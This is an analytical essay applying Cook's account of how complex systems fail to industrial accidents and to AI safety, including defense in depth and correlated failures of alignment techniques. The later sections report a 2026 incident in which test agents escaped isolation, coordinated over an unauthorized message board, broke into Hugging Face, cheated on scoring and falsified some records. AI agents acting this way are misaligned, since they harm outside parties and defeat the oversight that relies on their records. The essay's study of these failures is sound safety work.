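At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, many defenses failed for a single reason. An earthquake on March 11, 2011 cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started. About fifty minutes later, a tsunami came over the sea defenses and flooded most of the generators, along with electrical equipment that distributed their power. Without enough cooling, three reactors melted down.

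Point 3 still holds here, but only just. The wave caused a catastrophe only in combination with latent failures, including the plant's low-lying equipment and inadequate sea defenses. One air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running, and operators used it to cool two other reactors. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 meters was possible but had not built defenses against one.

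But a tsunami is not one of Cook's "small, apparently innocuous failures", and this one flooded a dozen generators together. Someone who counted each flooded generator as an independent failure would conclude that the accident was an astonishing coincidence, when it was as likely as a wave of that height. The same mistake is possible with any common-cause failure.

Yuan and colleagues describe a smaller case in a storage system that keeps several copies of each block of data on different machines. One client computer had corrupted memory, so nearly every block it read appeared to be damaged. It reported the copies as bad, though they were fine. The central server accepted the reports without checking and marked the blocks as permanently corrupted, which caused a massive data loss for everyone. The loss required two faults, one in the client and one in the server. Extra copies would not have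 prevented it, since the client would have reported those as bad too.

### Is there a root cause?

Cook argues in point 3 that every accident needs several faults and that none is sufficient alone. Cook concludes that no fault is *the* cause, and in point 7 calls attribution to a root cause "fundamentally wrong". Cook thinks people do this anyway because they have a social need to blame something specific. The footnote for this claim cites Laurence Goldman's *The Culture of Coincidence* (1993), about accidents and liability among the Huli of Papua New Guinea, and a 1990 dissertation by L. Tasca on the social construction of human error. Fieldwork of this kind can show that people choose causes for social reasons, but not that all the choices are equally useless for preventing accidents.

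Cook's point 3 implies that removing any one of the necessary faults would have prevented the accident. An investigator who calls one fault the root cause is wrong to ignore the others, but removing that fault in time would still have saved the patient.

Cook answers in point 15 that the same combination of failures is unlikely to recur. The case against root causes therefore depends on a factual claim about how often accidents repeat, and that frequency differs from one system to another.

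The 737 MAX crashes fit Cook's account poorly. The second came less than five months after the first, at a different airline with a different crew, and after Boeing had told pilots how to respond. Both planes had the same MCAS software, which Boeing had installed on hundreds of planes. Cook's constantly changing mixture of flaws is a fair description of a hospital, where nearly every department has its own oddities, but it fits much less well when a manufacturer copies the same flaw into every unit it sells. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare two sensors, a change worth making whatever else had contributed to the crashes. NASA's engineers likewise corrected the touchdown problem on a new lander, according to the Los Angeles Times.

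The same kinds of flaw may recur even when the exact combinations don't. The trivial error-handling mistakes that Yuan and colleagues found had combined with many kinds of initial faults. Fixing only the handler behind the latest outage would have gained little, as Cook says, but searching for every empty handler would have prevented outages that had not happened yet. Some flaws take part in many more combinations than others, and it makes sense to fix those first, whether or not anyone calls them root causes.

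Cook's argument against root causes is strongest for accidents that point 3 describes poorly. If minor events in surgery add up, as de Leval's results suggest, a baby may die after fifteen of them even though no single one was necessary. An investigator who named one distraction as the root cause would then be wrong even about that operation, because the baby would probably have died without the distraction.

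## What AI safety writers take from Cook

AI safety writers have taken up Cook's argument against root causes more clearly than his argument about layers. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analyzing catastrophic risks from AI, cites Cook's treatise for the advice that, in a complex system, asking how various factors contributed to a failure is more fruitful than looking for a root cause. The paper lists defense in depth separately, among its design principles, and defines it without mentioning Cook.

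*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) follows the same pattern. It lists Cook's treatise as further reading for the chapter on complex systems. Hendrycks recommends Leveson, Perrow and Nassim Taleb instead for the chapter on safety engineering, where a reader might expect to find Cook on defenses.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes a drawing of the Swiss cheese model but cites neither Cook nor Reason. The slices in the drawing are four areas of research: robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider setting in which people use AI. This is looser than Reason's version, where the slices are defenses, because research doesn't stop a hazard until someone uses it to build a defense. Hendrycks and colleagues call the drawing "highly simplified".

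More recent papers also reach conclusions like Cook's from other sources. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) attributes accidents to combinations of contributing factors and draws on Perrow and Leveson. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) takes a similar view, drawing on Leveson and the American standards agency NIST. Cook is therefore one of several sources for this view, and probably not the main reason AI developers talk about layered defenses.

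Hendrycks and Mazeika add a useful formula to Cook's account. They write risk roughly as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, divided by the ability to cope. Cook's practitioners, who recover from what the other defenses let through, belong mostly in that last term. But Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, their ability to cope may be zero, which would remove the defense Cook relied on most.

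### Defense in depth as policy

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, recommends defense in depth for general-purpose AI and compares it to protection against infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect, but together they can greatly reduce infections. For AI, the layers would include controls outside the model, such as controls on training data. The comparison is apt, and it also shows the main weakness of layers, which is that one cause can defeat several at once. For example, a person who distrusts public health advice may skip all three precautions.

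The report adds that defense in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own. It suits accidents, malfunctions and malicious use better than complex systemic risks. That seems right, since there may be no single point at which to stop a harm that builds up gradually across society.

AI companies have adopted the language too. According to Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), OpenAI lists defense in depth as a core principle, and Google DeepMind appeals to it in discussing misuse. *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety*, an article about their study, adds Anthropic and Microsoft to the list. But in an interview for the article, Leonard Dung, a philosopher, complained that "there has not been much systematic thinking" about what the principle requires.

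### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Florian Mai, a machine learning researcher, tried to do some of that thinking. They took seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI systems behave safely, and asked whether the same conditions could make several of them fail. They judged from existing research, without running experiments, whether each technique had a non-negligible chance of failing under each condition.

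They considered seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, often because it makes their AI less capable.
- **Capability jumps:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves very suddenly.
- **Early deception:** models learn to feign good behavior early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- **Broad misbehavior:** narrow training, such as on insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas.
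- **Hard checking:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- **Poor carry-over:** good behavior in training does not extend to new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that may defeat it, per Dung and Mai |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favors the ones they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| AI feedback | An AI does the rating, using principles that people wrote | All except cost |
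| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue in front of a human judge | All except early deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Early deception, poor carry-over |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
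| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger one on the results | Cost, poor carry-over |

The first three training techniques in the table, which are also the cheapest, share five of the seven conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have identical entries, so adding one to the other would cover no further conditions. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the training process that all three techniques rely on, a weakness similar to that of the DC-10's three hydraulic lines.

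Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Together they leave only poor carry-over fully uncovered, though the cost of debate is uncertain and, as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built it into a leading model. Scientist AI also looks good in theory, but it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for some time. Dung and Mai doubt that competing companies would accept this and suggest public funding.

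AI safety writers also advise researchers to favor techniques that fail in unusual conditions, even if they are individually less reliable. A technique that misses half of all hazards still halves the risk if it fails independently of the others.

It is easy to read too much into the table, because techniques that share a failure condition don't always fail together. Suppose that early deception arises one time in ten, and that two techniques fail only when it does, each half the time and independently of the other. Each then fails 5 percent of the time overall, and both fail 2.5 percent of the time. That is ten times the rate if their failures were fully independent (0.25 percent), but still half the risk of using only one. Dung and Mai's yes-or-no judgments would be the same if the second technique added no protection.

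Cost is also an odd entry, because it explains why a developer might never install a defense, not why an installed one would fail. Some of the judgments are questionable too. The discussion describes iterated amplification as vulnerable to deception and collusion, while the summary table seems to mark it as vulnerable to neither. Dung and Mai call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain".

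They leave out monitoring, safety testing and other safeguards around the model, which they agree belong in a full defense. So the study gives good reason to doubt that several training techniques act as independent layers, but it doesn't show that all of a company's defenses would fail together. *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety* goes further than the evidence when it reports that companies' conventional methods "all tend to fail simultaneously" in certain scenarios.

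### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a small failure of this kind at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model on people's ratings when a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favored whatever the raters liked least. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty meant to keep the text natural, so the output stayed fluent. The raters were told to score sexually explicit text very low, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

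One could count this as two faults, each insufficient alone, as in Cook's point 3, or as one bug with two effects, which would make it a common-cause failure. Either way, the missing overnight check was a further weakness.

The raters were the practitioners in this case. They were reading the output as it got worse but had no way to stop the run. The researchers suggested something like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker halt the line. This defense would have taken little effort to add and wouldn't have depended on the code being right.

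### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much more serious failure at OpenAI got past more defenses. The company was testing how well AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, could exploit security flaws. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They obtained limited internal data and, according to OpenAI's technical report, copied four private code repositories. OpenAI's customers were unaffected.

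Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous hacking in its public products, to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the safeguards on those products would have recognized the incident as unsafe.

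Other defenses were in place but failed. The agents were supposed to be cut off from each other and, in these tests, from the internet. Both barriers depended partly on the same internal service for installing software, and the agents found ways to misuse it to get around both. A weakness in one service therefore undermined two defenses that might look separate on a diagram.

People also noticed parts of the problem well before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

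A week later, the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on July 7. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. By the next day, agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.

According to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own anomaly detection and disclosed it on July 16. An alert from OpenAI's monitoring led to the discovery on July 19, and the company connected the two events a day later.

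Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Cook would urge caution about judging this in hindsight. People running a hacking test expect to see hacking, so the June alert probably looked less alarming at the time than it does now. That is less of an excuse for the organization as a whole, because internet access broke the rules of the test whatever happened next, and the people who restarted the tests did not have the same information as those who had seen it.

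### How many faults were necessary?

The break-in had several contributing factors, which fits Cook's account. Besides the missing filters, the vulnerable service and the unheeded warnings, Hugging Face had its own security flaws, and some of its users' credentials were exposed on the internet. OpenAI also found that cheating had increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had reinforced it.

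The test was flawed too, because many of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Somebody could have found this latent failure in advance by looking at the scores, without foreseeing a break-in.

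But listing the contributors doesn't show that each was necessary. With 700 agents trying different approaches, some might have found another way in if one flaw had been missing. Wijk and colleagues can't settle this, because OpenAI's internal investigation was outside their scope and they did not check its claims.

The two accounts also differ on what the agents were after. OpenAI says the search for solutions online was a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Most agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating but wrongly believed the scorer would also check their method. If this is right, an accurate description of the scoring might have prevented the attack, while better protection of the answers might not have.

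The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent "root cause" investigations of such incidents. Cook would have disliked the name, but the proposed method is well suited to testing point 3. Investigators would rerun the models in similar situations and, ideally, remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changed. This is close to repeating an accident with one latent failure removed, which nobody can do with a bypass operation. It would take many runs, since agents don't do the same thing every time, and METR's more limited investigation already used about $400,000 in computing credits.

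### Where the comparison with hospitals breaks down

The most important difference is that AI agents can search for gaps in the defenses against them, while a hazard such as a drug cannot. The hospital imagined earlier, whose defenses miss one hazard in 10,000, would take a century to face 10,000 hazards. A thousand agents making ten attempts each could make 10,000 attempts in a day, with a 63 percent chance that at least one would get past equally reliable defenses. This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that the agents learn nothing from their failures and share nothing with each other.

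A commenter on the article about Dung and Mai's study made the related objection that an intelligent adversary can cause normally unrelated failures to coincide, so studying how often they coincide by chance is beside the point. This is a strong objection to multiplying failure rates, but a weaker one to making defenses different from each other, because four different defenses are still more work to defeat than four that fall to the same trick. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from July, that security controls must be "independent of one another".

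Agents can also interfere with the records of their own actions, which monitoring and accident investigation both depend on. In the bypass operation, a foil cover hid the emptying drug bag by chance, whereas agents at OpenAI researched ways to falsify their records. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

The defenses are also less mature. AI developers have had less time than hospitals or airlines to build them, and protections that worked on one model may fail on the next. Aviation's good record therefore does not show that a similar number of layers would make AI about as safe.

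Cook says that practitioners also need experience of failure. The incident gave OpenAI's staff some, since few of them can have seen hundreds of agents organize themselves in this way before. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says that it is strengthening its monitoring and isolation, which is roughly how Cook would hope people use a near miss. But Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects, can't be tolerated even once. People can therefore learn about it only from smaller failures, which may not resemble it.

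Speed makes the practitioner's job harder still. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents do, which means giving machines some of the work Cook assigned to people. Wijk and colleagues had already done this in their investigation. They had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable".
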